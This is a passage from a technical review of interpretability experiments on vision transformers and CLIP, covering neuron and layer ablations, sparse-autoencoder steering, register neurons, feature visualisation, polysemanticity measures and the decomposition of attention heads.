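The formula leaves out any effect the neuron's output has by changing where later heads attend or by passing through later MLPs.

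To test how much these effects matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced them with their averages over about 5,000 images, for all neurons in a layer at once. ImageNet accuracy dropped most for layers 8 to 10, and fell to 29.6% for layer 9. When they instead averaged the neurons' activations and let the later layers recompute, accuracy was 52.3%. Averaging only one of the routes by which the neurons affect the output therefore lowered accuracy far more than averaging the activations themselves.

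The two results can both hold because the tests do different things. The first subtracts the neurons' share from a finished calculation, so the outputs of later layers do not change. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair. Erasure, in which later MLPs always cancel part of what layer 9 writes, would also produce this difference. Either way, the second-order effect describes what a neuron contributes in the intact network and does not predict what happens when the neuron is removed.

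Each neuron's effect was also concentrated on a few images. The researchers could replace the effect with its average on nearly all images without much loss of accuracy, as long as they left it unchanged where it was largest. When they replaced it on only the 100 images with the largest effects, accuracy fell significantly. They conclude that a neuron matters for less than 2% of images. In the ImageNet validation set, 2% is 1,000 images, the same number as in 20 classes.

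A neuron's effect nearly always points in the same direction, so the neuron can be described in words. CLIP places images and texts in one space, which let Gandelsman and colleagues write each direction as a weighted sum of text vectors. One neuron's list included both "yacht" and "cabriolet". To test whether such combinations could mislead CLIP, they took pairs of classes, collected words linked to the wrong class through important neurons, and had an image generator combine those objects with the right class. Of 100 images per pair, an average of 22.7 made CLIP confuse dogs and deer, and the averages for four other pairs were between 5.3 and 8.0. With words from random neurons, the average was never above 1.3. The success rates are modest, but this is a causal test of the descriptions, and the random neurons are a fair control.

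The first claim on the list is that removing one unit hardly changes overall accuracy but can lower accuracy on a single class by ten points or more. The part about overall accuracy very probably holds for most neurons in vision transformers. If each neuron matters on under 2% of images and others encode the same concept, deleting one can hardly change the average. The part about single classes is untested. A neuron that matters on so few images could still matter a lot for one class, but redundancy could prevent a large loss. Testing this would require deleting neurons one at a time and measuring accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes separately.

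### Turning units up instead of off

Redundancy is less of an obstacle for steering, because other units cannot easily hide a signal that a researcher has made very strong. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many parts of CLIP's ViT-B/32 one can steer in this way. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, each with 49,152 features for 768 coordinates. Then they set one feature to a high value at every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their steerability score is

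$$S_f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{I \in \mathcal I}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde P_I(v) - P_I(v)\big)^2,$$

where $P_I(v)$ and $\tilde P_I(v)$ are the probabilities of word $v$ for image $I$ before and after steering. A feature that moves all the probability to one word scores about 1. One that spreads it evenly over ten words scores 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, which is the threshold they used for calling a feature steerable.

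In the deeper layers, 10–15% of features counted as steerable. In a sample of 12,000 features from layer 11, 1,322 did, and about 100 of those moved nearly all the probability to a single concept, such as "dragon". A similar proportion of the model's own units were steerable, but there are far fewer units than features. When a quarter of each were sampled, the units could steer the model toward about 50 of the 5,000 words, and the features toward about 550.

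Joseph and colleagues call these units neurons, but they appear to be coordinates of the residual stream. A quarter of the 768 coordinates is 192, and a quarter of the features is 12,288. Each coordinate therefore reached about 0.26 words on average, and each feature about 0.04. The SAE's advantage is that it provides many more units to intervene on, since a typical feature is no more effective than a typical coordinate, at least by this count.

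We also can't infer what a feature normally does from its steerability. Joseph and colleagues set features to 150 because higher values made no further difference, and they acknowledge that this may push activations outside their usual range. At that strength, even a feature that CLIP hardly uses could shift the model's output toward "dragon" for every image.

Their ablations are more informative on this point. In photographs of celebrities, CLIP's gender predictions depend partly on blond hair. Joseph and colleagues selected the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that were more active on blond people and set them to zero. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1% at best. Doing the same with the model's own coordinates improved it only in the first layer, to 78.9%. The gain is small, and they report the best SAE for each layer, but the contrast makes sense if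 one coordinate mixes hair colour with many other things.

The team also tried to protect CLIP from typographic attacks, in which someone writes a word such as "tiger" across a picture of something else and CLIP often classifies the picture as a tiger. Deleting 495 features that respond to text raised accuracy on one set of attacked images from 66% to 72% and lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. Deleting about 1% of a dictionary's features can thus affect one ability and leave most others largely unchanged, much as in ResNet-50.

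Steering seems to work on more than one size of CLIP. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a method that amplifies the most active SAE features of the class token. The method improved accuracy on all three datasets tested with the larger ViT-L/14, though by less than with ViT-B/16.

### A few neurons with a large effect

One group of ViT neurons is an exception to the pattern of small overall effects, and its discovery began with unusual patch tokens. Timothée Darcet and colleagues showed in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that some large ViTs develop a few patch tokens with very large norms, usually on uniform background such as sky. These tokens receive much of the class token's attention and carry information about the whole image instead of their own patch.

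Darcet and colleagues interpreted the high-norm patch tokens as scratch space. The network seems to need somewhere to store global information and uses the tokens of patches that contain little information. They therefore trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. In a DINOv2 model with four registers, the only high-norm tokens were registers.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that the large norms in a ViT-B/16 from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, appear after the MLP of layer 6. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP were consistently very active at the patches with large norms. Jiang and colleagues then searched the early layers for the ten neurons with the highest average activation at those patches and named them register neurons.

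To test whether these neurons control where the large norms appear, the team copied each neuron's highest activation on an image to a chosen patch and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The large norm moved to the chosen patch, and so did the class token's attention. The team could also arrange the high-norm patches in the shape of a heart. The same intervention on random neurons had little effect.

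Setting the register neurons to zero lowered ImageNet performance by about 20%, a large loss given that they make up 0.03% of the model's 36,864 MLP neurons. When Jiang and colleagues instead moved these neurons' activations to one extra token outside the image, accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

This comparison is the most useful part of the study because an ablation alone would have ranked these ten neurons among the most important in the network, and one might have concluded that they recognise something vital. But the network can do without their activity at any particular patch, because it needs a large norm somewhere and the location hardly matters. Jiang and colleagues point out that matching activations to image content could not have revealed such a role.

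In Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet, no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. A fair comparison with the register neurons would remove ten channels at once, chosen for their effect on overall accuracy, and the 20% does not show how much one register neuron matters by itself. Still, ViTs of this kind are an exception to the claim that small deletions have little effect on overall accuracy. This also matters for experiments that delete neurons at random, as Morcos and colleagues did with channels. A random tenth of this model's neurons has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten register neurons, so the damage could vary a lot between draws.

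A high-norm token also loses the content of its own patch. Jiang and colleagues used this against typographic attacks by moving the large norms onto the written word. The attacks' success rate fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, almost exactly the same as when they painted over the word with an average colour. A high-norm token from a patch of sky, for example, may instead hold a summary of the whole image. In DINOv2, a linear classifier reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet using a single high-norm token, against 73.3% using a token from the centre of the image. Anyone who copies or deletes patch tokens in such a model should therefore check their norms first.

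It is still unclear how common register neurons are, because Jiang and colleagues mostly studied two models. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines high-norm tokens across architectures and counts the top 2% of each model's norms as outliers. By that definition every model has outliers, even one whose norms are nearly equal, so the count can't be interpreted without the shape of the distribution. Jiang and colleagues instead used a fixed threshold for each model.

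The register neurons are also relevant to the claim that zero ablation does less damage than mean ablation. These neurons take extreme values at a few tokens, so neither replacement is neutral. Zero ablation removes the large norm, and replacing the activations with their average over all images would put a weak version of it at every token. The two methods have not been compared directly on ViT neurons.

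### Removing whole layers

Andreas Veit deleted blocks from ResNets in 2016 and later helped run the corresponding experiment on ViTs. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) removed the attention step, the MLP or both from one layer of a trained ViT, so that the tokens passed along the shortcut unchanged. Doing this to any single layer except the first did not substantially reduce accuracy.

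Two newer studies give similar results on other models. Melander and colleagues report a loss of about 10% for one MLP or attention step in ViT-B, which is larger than the average of 2.1 points that Kousar and Zia measured for the attention steps of DeiT-Small. The models differ, and Kousar and Zia used mean ablation.

The claim that a network still works after losing a block therefore holds for ViTs, except for the first layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports the same pattern in language models, where only the first layer was crucial, and notes that Veit and colleagues had also found the first layer of ResNets unusually important. The tolerance probably comes from the shortcut connections that all three kinds of network have, but these do not explain why the first layer matters more.

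In DeiT-Small, replacing the first attention step's output with its average (mean ablation) reduced performance by only 1.4 points. The first layer may therefore matter because of its MLP, or because of a constant that deletion removes and mean ablation keeps. Testing deletion and mean ablation separately on the attention step and the MLP would distinguish these possibilities.

When Bhojanapalli and colleagues removed several random layers and always kept the first, accuracy declined gradually. Three further patterns emerged:

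- Larger models tolerated more removals.
- Models pre-trained on more data tolerated fewer.
- Removing MLPs did less damage than removing the same number of attention steps, whereas language models seem to behave in the opposite way.

Among Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, those that generalised better also tolerated more removals. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' study, more pre-training data made ViTs more fragile, even though it usually improves their accuracy on new images. They suggest that a model with more to learn makes fuller use of its layers. The two studies removed different things, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that one cannot infer a ViT's accuracy from its robustness to deletion, or vice versa.

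The mild effect of removing an MLP also seems inconsistent with the 20% loss from ten register neurons. Those neurons can lie in several early layers, so removing one MLP may leave enough of them to produce a large norm. Some of Bhojanapalli and colleagues' models may also have had no register neurons.

Another early study, *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), dropped a share of the features entering each block. ViT-L held up well with up to a quarter of them removed. The paper also tests a ResNet-50 but advises against comparing the numbers because the architectures are so different. For example, dropping features at the last layer did almost no harm in either architecture. In the ResNet, this is probably because averaging over positions smooths out the gaps, whereas in the ViTs the dropped features belonged to patch tokens, which the classifier never uses.

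The remaining claim, that early layers matter more than late ones, broadly holds for attention steps. In DeiT-Small, the second and third attention steps were the most damaging to remove. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tried a gentler intervention, in which patches could exchange information with the class token but not with one another. This had relatively little effect on accuracy in the last few layers but did serious damage in the first layers. They also restricted patches to attending only to nearby patches throughout the network. Accuracy fell gradually, and in most cases much less than when they blocked the same number of connections at random, so these ViTs depend more on local exchange than their architecture requires.

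For neurons, the evidence suggests the opposite but is weaker. The second-order effects in CLIP's ViT-B/32 were largest in layers 8 to 10 of 12, and in a larger ViT they were spread over more layers. That measure excludes any effect a neuron has on the output through later MLPs, which probably matters more in early layers because more MLPs follow them. No one has tested in ViTs whether deleting an early neuron does more damage than deleting a late one, as was true of channels in Morcos and colleagues' networks.

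## Do the same features appear in vision transformers?

Researchers found features for edges, curves, fur and dog heads in InceptionV1 by examining single channels. A ViT has several kinds of unit to examine: MLP neurons, the coordinates of the residual stream, the queries, keys and values inside attention heads, and the features that an SAE extracts. Whether the same features appear depends a good deal on which kind researchers examine.

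### The Spider-Man neuron

The best-known abstract feature in an image network was found in a convolutional network, though it is easy to mistake for a finding about ViTs because it comes from CLIP. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied RN50x4, a CLIP ResNet with roughly four times the computation of a ResNet-50, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. One of its neurons responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found it while looking through the images that activate each neuron most. The team called such neurons multimodal because they respond to one subject across photographs, drawings and text.

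The team also synthesised images that strongly activate a neuron, steering them towards a kind of picture such as a face or text, and measured how neurons respond to images of dictionary words. For some neurons, Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images to plot what each level of activation indicates about the picture. He found that neurons sometimes behave differently at medium and strong activations. The images that activate a neuron most can therefore be misleading about what it usually does, which is a problem for any study that identifies features from those images.

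The Spider-Man neuron also shows how hard it is to count a neuron's meanings. A spider and a man in a red costume look nothing alike, but they belong to one subject. The neuron counts as polysemantic if we group images by appearance, but not if we group them by subject.

### Which ViT units give clear pictures

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, tried to synthesise such images for ViTs, mainly ViT-B/16. For unit $i$ in layer $l$, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to find, in outline,

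$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \sum_p f_{l,i}(x)_p \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x),$$

where $f_{l,i}(x)_p$ is the unit's activation at patch $p$. The term $\mathrm{TV}(x)$ measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so the penalty discourages speckled images. At every step they also shifted the image, changed its colours and added noise. Next to each result they placed the ImageNet photographs that activated the unit most.

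MLP neurons, measured after the GELU, gave recognisable pictures. Queries, keys and values gave fine-grained patterns with no clear content, which looked much the same in early and deep layers. The inputs to the attention steps were roughly interpretable in early layers but tangled in deeper ones.

Ghiasi and colleagues think the reason is that a layer's keys have only 768 dimensions in which to store many features, while its MLP has 3,072 hidden units. That is plausible, but the GELU also acts on each MLP neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align features with single neurons, and nothing comparable acts on individual keys or values.

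As in CNNs, the MLP neurons responded to edges and textures in early layers, then to parts of objects, then to whole objects. One neuron in layer 5 responded to gravel. In a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, it was active at the patches of road and inactive at the lizard.

In the last layer, however, a neuron for shopping carts was active almost evenly across the image, so its activation map no longer showed where the cart was. To test how far the last layer mixes information, Ghiasi and colleagues took the classifier that ViT-B/16 normally applies to the class token and applied it to single patch tokens. The patch tokens averaged 75.75% accuracy, compared with 84.20% for the class token. This seems to conflict with Raghu and colleagues' finding that late patch tokens in a standard ViT give poor classification accuracy. But the two teams used different trained models, and Raghu and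 colleagues trained a new classifier on only ten images per class. In ViTs that mix their tokens this thoroughly, a last-layer neuron can show that an object is present but not where it is.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, object to the way Ghiasi and colleagues make their images. They argue that the added noise is so large at first that the procedure is effectively a random search for activating images, and that without the noise the images become unintelligible again. This objection weakens the comparison between MLP neurons and keys, since a different procedure might work on keys. It matters less for the gravel neuron, because real photographs support the same interpretation.

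### Abstract concepts in CLIP's ViT

Ghiasi and colleagues found units in a ViT version of CLIP that they did not see in ViTs trained only as classifiers. One in layer 5 responded to separate pictures placed side by side, as in a before-and-after comparison. Others responded to views from above or to many copies of the same object. The top images for one unit in layer 10 included skeletons, zombies and bloody weapons, which the researchers summarised as morbidity. Another unit responded to boomboxes, speakers and a record player.

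These units resemble the abstract neurons in CLIP's ResNet. Both architectures have them, which suggests that learning from captions matters more than convolution or attention. A caption may mention that something is "seen from above", but this is rarely useful for classification. There is less evidence than for the ResNet, though. The published figures show only seven of the ten most activating images for the morbidity and music units, and all of them come from ImageNet. They do not show whether the morbidity unit also responds to the written word "death", as a multimodal neuron in Goh and colleagues' sense should.

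### Features across all layers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) is the most systematic search for ViT features so far. It trains SAEs on the residual stream of three Base-size ViTs: one trained on labels, one from CLIP and one trained with DINOv2, which needs no labels. It uses TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest feature activations for each token and set the rest to zero. With the chosen settings, the SAEs explain more than 85% of the variation in the activations.

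To compare features with the model's own neurons, the researchers made 640 visualisations per layer. They rated each one as interpretable (1), perhaps interpretable (0.5) or not (0) without knowing whether it showed a feature or a neuron. Sixteen people from outside the field did the same. Both groups rated the features as more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. The neurons appear to be coordinates of the residual stream, so the result does not show that SAE features are clearer than MLP neurons.

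The researchers then labelled 200 features per layer in each model, 6,600 in all. Colours and lines were common in early layers, and objects in late ones. One feature in the middle of the network responded to the foreheads of various animals. Features in the middle layers were generally the hardest to interpret. Some seemed to represent vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects, and both are hard to recognise from a few photographs.

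Early ViT features were easier to interpret than one might expect when the display showed the patches that activated them most. Many were active at only one or a few patches, so a whole photograph revealed almost nothing about them. Someone who looked only at whole images might wrongly conclude that the early layers contain few interpretable features.

### Curves and positions

In the second layer of the ViT trained on labels, the researchers found a family of curve features. They drew images with a curve inside every patch, varied the curve's angle and curvature, and recorded each feature's strongest response at each angle. Each feature responded most strongly to a particular angle, and together the features covered the full circle, much as the curve detectors in InceptionV1 do.

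The resemblance is less complete than the plots suggest. They show only the strongest response over many patches and curvatures, so they leave out any curves of the right angle that a feature misses. Each curve also lay inside a single patch. A ViT could detect such a curve without attention, because the whole curve is in one token's 768 pixel values. The experiment does not show how these features respond to an arc that crosses several patches, like the rim of a wheel.

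Another early feature responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner falls within a single patch. A filter in the first layers of InceptionV1 avoids this limitation because it moves across the image in small steps. Both networks may therefore detect corners but respond differently when a photograph is shifted by eight pixels.

The ViT also had features for position, which responded to particular rows, columns or patches largely regardless of their content. The researchers found them automatically by computing how much a patch's position reveals about whether a feature is active. Together they covered the whole image. In deeper layers they became more diffuse, and some contributed to more complex features, such as one that responds to the left side of an object. The researchers compare the position features with position neurons in language models rather than with anything in InceptionV1,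 which makes sense because a ViT, unlike a CNN, adds a position vector to every token.

They traced an upward-arching curve feature in layer 3 back through the network to see how the ViT builds it. Colour contrasts in layer 0 fed a line feature in layer 1, lines fed a curve feature in layer 2, and lines and curves together fed the feature in layer 3. They call this mechanistically similar to InceptionV1. The order of the steps is similar, but the evidence differs. Cammarata and colleagues read the InceptionV1 circuit from its weights and then rebuilt it by hand. The ViT circuit consists of estimated influences between features and does not show how the attention steps and MLPs turn lines into curves.

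### Are ViT neurons more polysemantic?

Papers on ViTs often state that ViT neurons are more polysemantic than CNN neurons. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* cites three works for this claim. Two are theoretical studies of transformers and of superposition in toy models, and they do not compare trained image networks. The third, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025), provides the measurement.

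For each neuron, Dreyer and colleagues collected the images that activate it most and used a separate model, such as a version of CLIP, to turn each image into a vector $v_i$. A neuron's clarity is the average cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors,

$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \cos(v_i, v_j).$$

To measure polysemanticity, they divided the images into two clusters and added up the vectors in each, which gives $s_1$ and $s_2$:

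$$\text{polysemanticity} = 1 - \cos(s_1, s_2).$$

If the top images of a neuron form two clusters, cats' faces and car bonnets, and the two sums have a cosine similarity of 0.3, the neuron scores 0.7. If both clusters contain dogs and the similarity is 0.9, it scores 0.1. In tests with more than 200 people, these scores correlated fairly well with human judgements (above 0.74).

Dreyer and colleagues compared neurons in the penultimate layer of ResNets and ViTs trained on ImageNet and found that the ResNets had clearer neurons. They attribute this to the ReLU, which lets a high activation stand for one specific pattern, while ViTs without ReLUs can superimpose several concepts on the same neuron.

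This comparison is probably unfair to ViTs. The layer just before a ViT's classifier is the residual stream, which has only 768 coordinates in ViT-B/16, compared with 2,048 channels in ResNet-50. Dreyer and colleagues themselves suggest that the narrow ResNet-18 is more polysemantic because it has too few neurons for its features. Residual-stream coordinates can also be negative. Cammarata noticed in CLIP's ResNet that whatever drives a neuron below zero before the ReLU is often interpretable too. A signed coordinate can pass on both meanings, but the images that activate it most show only one of them. MLP neurons would be a closer match for channels.

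Training also matters. Dreyer and colleagues found clearer neurons in a ResNet-50 trained with a longer recipe than in the original, which has the same architecture. The score depends, too, on how the scoring model measures similarity. A neuron that responds to V shapes would look polysemantic if the model grouped images by subject, which is the same disagreement as the one over InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron.

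Zimmermann and colleagues made a better-matched comparison, though of a slightly different property. They tested nine models, including GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B, and a ResNet and a ViT trained with CLIP's method. They sampled units only from the MLPs in the ViTs, but from convolutions, normalisation layers and block outputs in most of the CNNs.

For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then judged which of two new images activated it more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. More than 1,900 people took part, and the main dataset contains 76,000 answers about 767 units.

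With natural photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. ViT-B and ConvNeXt did somewhat worse than GoogLeNet, but most differences between models were not statistically significant, and Zimmermann and colleagues considered none large enough to matter in practice. ConvNeXt has no attention, so if the small drop is real, attention is a less likely cause than something the newer networks share, such as the GELU activation or their training recipes.

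In both CLIP models, the ResNet and the ViT, units in later layers were clearly easier to understand than units in earlier ones. The same architectures trained on ImageNet showed this pattern much more weakly, so training seems to matter more than architecture for this pattern.

This does not directly refute the claim about polysemanticity, because people can predict a unit that has two meanings. If the nine examples include both cats and cars, people can easily choose a new photograph of a car. The test also used the most extreme images at first. When Zimmermann and colleagues instead chose new images from around the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy fell sharply for ResNet-50 and CLIP's ResNet. They did not repeat this harder test on ViTs. So in CNNs too, people mostly understand only a channel's strongest activations.

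The claim is probably true of residual-stream coordinates. For MLP neurons, there is little evidence of a large difference.

### Does the network use the features?

A ViT could contain a feature for graffiti that later layers ignore, and its top images would look exactly the same. To find out which features matter for a prediction, the researchers built what they call a residual replacement model. It represents the ViT as a graph in which each node is an SAE feature, averaged over all tokens, or the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Edges connect features in neighbouring layers. The importance of the edge from feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ is

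$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u'),$$

where $m$ is the score of the target class relative to the average class, and $u'$ is the median value of $u$ over the dataset. If $u$ is 3 above its median, each unit of $u$ adds 0.5 to $d$, and each unit of $d$ adds 2 to the score, then the edge has an importance of 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3.

The researchers select the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the layer before that most influence those, and so on back to the start. The resulting circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple contained features for green in layers 0 to 5, round shapes from layer 6, round fruits by layer 8 and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9.

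The edges are estimates from gradients, so the researchers checked the circuits by ablation. They replaced everything outside a circuit $C$ with its median value and computed

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $G$ is the whole graph and $\varnothing$ is a circuit with no features. If the full model scores 10, the empty circuit 2 and the chosen circuit 8, faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 75%. These are the averages over circuits of different sizes, in percent, for 1,500 ImageNet images:

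| What the circuit contains | ViT trained on labels | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Selected neurons | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Random SAE features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Selected SAE features | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

The selected features did far better than random ones, so the model uses many of them. Their advantage over neurons is harder to interpret. Most SAE features are inactive on any given image, and replacing an inactive feature's activation with a median of zero changes nothing. Neurons are nearly always active, so replacing their activations nearly always removes something.

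High faithfulness also does not prove that the features influence one another as the graph suggests. To test that, the researchers ablated a circuit's features in one layer and measured the activations of its features in later layers. In the ViT trained on labels, those activations fell by about 55% on average, compared with 36% for random circuits. So the links are partly real, but the gap between these circuits and random ones is much smaller here than it is for faithfulness.

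The most practical test concerned spurious cues, things that often appear with an object but are not part of it. The researchers chose seven ImageNet classes with known cues, such as graffiti for freight cars, bird feeders for hummingbirds and eucalyptus for koalas. For each class, they traced the circuit for a single image, identified the cue's feature by hand and ablated it.

They then used the AUC to measure how well the class score separated images of the real object from images that contained only the cue. For freight cars, this is the probability that a random image of a freight car gets a higher freight-car score than a random image of graffiti without one. Ablating one feature per class raised the AUC, averaged over the classes, from 0.854 to 0.904, while ordinary accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%. An existing method that analyses all the training images of a class reached an AUC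 of 0.917, so the ablation achieved about four-fifths of that method's improvement. This is good evidence that the ViT used those features, and that a feature found in one image matters for other images of its class.

Dreyer and colleagues had less success removing cues from a CNN. They trained a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, to recognise melanoma. Some of its neurons responded to reddish skin, plasters and rulers, none of which should affect the diagnosis. Deleting 40 of the 512 neurons in the penultimate layer slightly improved accuracy on clean images, but the network remained sensitive to the cues. When the researchers tinted images red, accuracy on the images without melanoma still dropped by more than 20%, so redness evidently affected the answer by other routes too. Only retraining on images with added cues reduced the problem substantially.

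The ViT team deleted SAE features and the VGG-16 team deleted neurons, on different tasks and with different tests, so their results don't show that cues are easier to remove from ViTs. An SAE trained on the VGG-16 might have found a redness feature spread over many neurons, including some that looked unrelated to redness.

Tests that hide part of the image can also mislead. Ghiasi and colleagues found a ViT unit that responds to grass and snow behind a wolf, and tested whether ViTs use such backgrounds more than CNNs do. With the main object masked, the correct class was among ViT-B/16's top five predictions for 31.6% of images, compared with 18.7% for ResNet-50. But the ResNet also lost more accuracy when they masked the background. Jain and colleagues showed that blacked-out regions disrupt a ResNet more than a ViT, so some of the gap may come from the mask rather than from the ViT's use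 of backgrounds. Ablating the grass-and-snow unit would test more directly whether the ViT relies on it.

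## What do interventions on attention heads show?

ResNet-50 has no attention heads, so there are no earlier results about heads to replicate. But some questions about channels also apply to heads, such as whether certain heads handle specific kinds of information, and whether removing a head has the effect we would expect from its label. Most of the evidence comes from CLIP's ViTs, because researchers can compare parts of CLIP's image vector directly with text.

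### Splitting CLIP's image vector into heads and tokens

Before their study of CLIP's neurons, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, showed how to write the image vector of a CLIP ViT as a sum over layers, heads and tokens. CLIP multiplies the final class token by a matrix $P$ to get the image vector $M(I)$. The final class token is the running sum of everything the layers added to it, so, leaving out normalisation,

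$$M(I) = P z^{0}_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l} P\,[\mathrm{attention}_l]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l} P\,[\mathrm{MLP}_l]_{\text{cls}}.$$

The first term is the same for every image, because the class token always starts from the same learned vector. The attention terms split further. Head $h$ in layer $l$ gives token $i$ a share $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ of the class token's attention and multiplies that token by a fixed matrix $W^{l,h}$. The attention part of the image vector is therefore

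$$\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = \alpha_i^{l,h}\, P\, W^{l,h} z_i^{l-1}.$$

ViT-B/16 has 28,368 such terms (12 layers × 12 heads × 197 tokens). Summing one head's terms over all tokens gives that head's contribution to the image vector. Summing one token's terms over all layers and heads gives the contribution from that token's position.

Each term lies in the space CLIP shares between images and texts, so its dot product with a text vector measures how much it adds to the match with that text. Suppose a head gives half its attention to a patch that shows the Eiffel Tower, and the patch's vector, after multiplication by $W^{l,h}$ and $P$, has a dot product of 4 with the vector for "Photo taken in Paris, France". The patch then adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the match through this head. For one head in the larger ViT-L/14, the patches that contributed most to this description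 showed the Eiffel Tower.

Gandelsman and colleagues replaced terms with their averages over ImageNet images to find out which ones matter. Replacing the terms of all MLPs at once lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.2% to 67.0% in ViT-B/16, from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L/14 and from 78.0% to 76.3% in ViT-H/14. Replacing the attention terms of all layers except the last four also made little difference, but replacing those of the last four reduced accuracy drastically.

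This kind of ablation measures only direct effects, because it edits the list of terms after the network has finished, when the later layers have already received the early layers' output. It therefore doesn't show that the MLPs and early layers do little. Bhojanapalli and colleagues removed a layer and let the rest of the network respond, and found that removing the first layer harmed a ViT's performance the most. Attention is also important partly because CLIP produces its output from the class token, which starts with no information about the image and can get it only through attention.

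Editing the list has the advantage of ruling out self-repair. Later layers cannot compensate for the edit. The final normalisation cannot either, because the researchers fix its scale at the value from the original run.

### Naming the heads

Gandelsman and colleagues labelled heads with an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts from a pool of 3,498 image descriptions, most of which ChatGPT wrote, and treats each head separately:

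1. Record the head's contribution to the image vector for many images.
2. Find the description along whose direction these contributions vary most.
3. Remove that direction from the contributions and from the remaining descriptions, then repeat.

For one head in ViT-L, the first three descriptions were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", so the researchers labelled it a shape head. Other heads had descriptions of colours, numbers of objects, places or single letters. To check that the descriptions captured most of what the heads contribute, the researchers reduced each of the 64 heads in the last four layers to its 60 text directions and replaced everything else with averages. This lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.3% to 72.8%. Random directions and common English words did worse than the descriptions at every number of directions tested.

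A label such as "shape head" can still overstate what a head does. TextSpan lists descriptions that account for variation in a head's output, and a person then has to decide what they have in common. For some heads, they have little in common. The descriptions for one head in layer 20 were of wood carving, Spain, Bora Bora, a preschool teacher and a breeze. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such heads may have no coherent role, that the pool of descriptions may lack the right ones, or that some heads have a clear role only in combination with others.

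Several heads can also share a property. At least four of the 64 heads have mostly colours at the top of their lists, and even more have mostly places. Deleting one colour head would probably have little effect on how well CLIP represents colour, as with deleting one of several neurons for the same concept. The most informative tests remove all the heads for a property together.

### Removing the background from a decision

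Gandelsman and colleagues ran such a test on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Models often mistake a land bird on water for a water bird. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. The researchers chose the heads whose descriptions concerned places and replaced their direct contributions with averages. As a control, they did the same with ten random heads, repeated this five times, and kept the best result.

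| Heads replaced | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads, best of five sets | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Place heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

Intervening on the place heads helped more than intervening on random heads in every model, so the heads' labels had some predictive value. But the 25-point gain in ViT-L overstates that value, because one random set gained 10 points. Random sets might help because they happen to include place heads, or because almost any disturbance shifts CLIP's answers towards the bird it had predicted too rarely.

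In ViT-L, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% on land birds over water and from 66.2% to 77.8% on water birds over land, while it hardly changed for the two groups with matching backgrounds. A simple shift towards predicting "land bird" would have lowered accuracy on water birds over land. In ViT-H, accuracy on water birds over water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%. Some loss would be expected if the water background had been helping the model recognize these birds.

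### Vision transformers other than CLIP

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the method to DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT. One problem was that some of these networks merge patches or restrict attention to windows, so each would need its own derivation. The researchers automated the derivations with an algorithm that works backwards from the output through the recorded computation. It splits every linear step into a sum and stops wherever it meets a nonlinear one.

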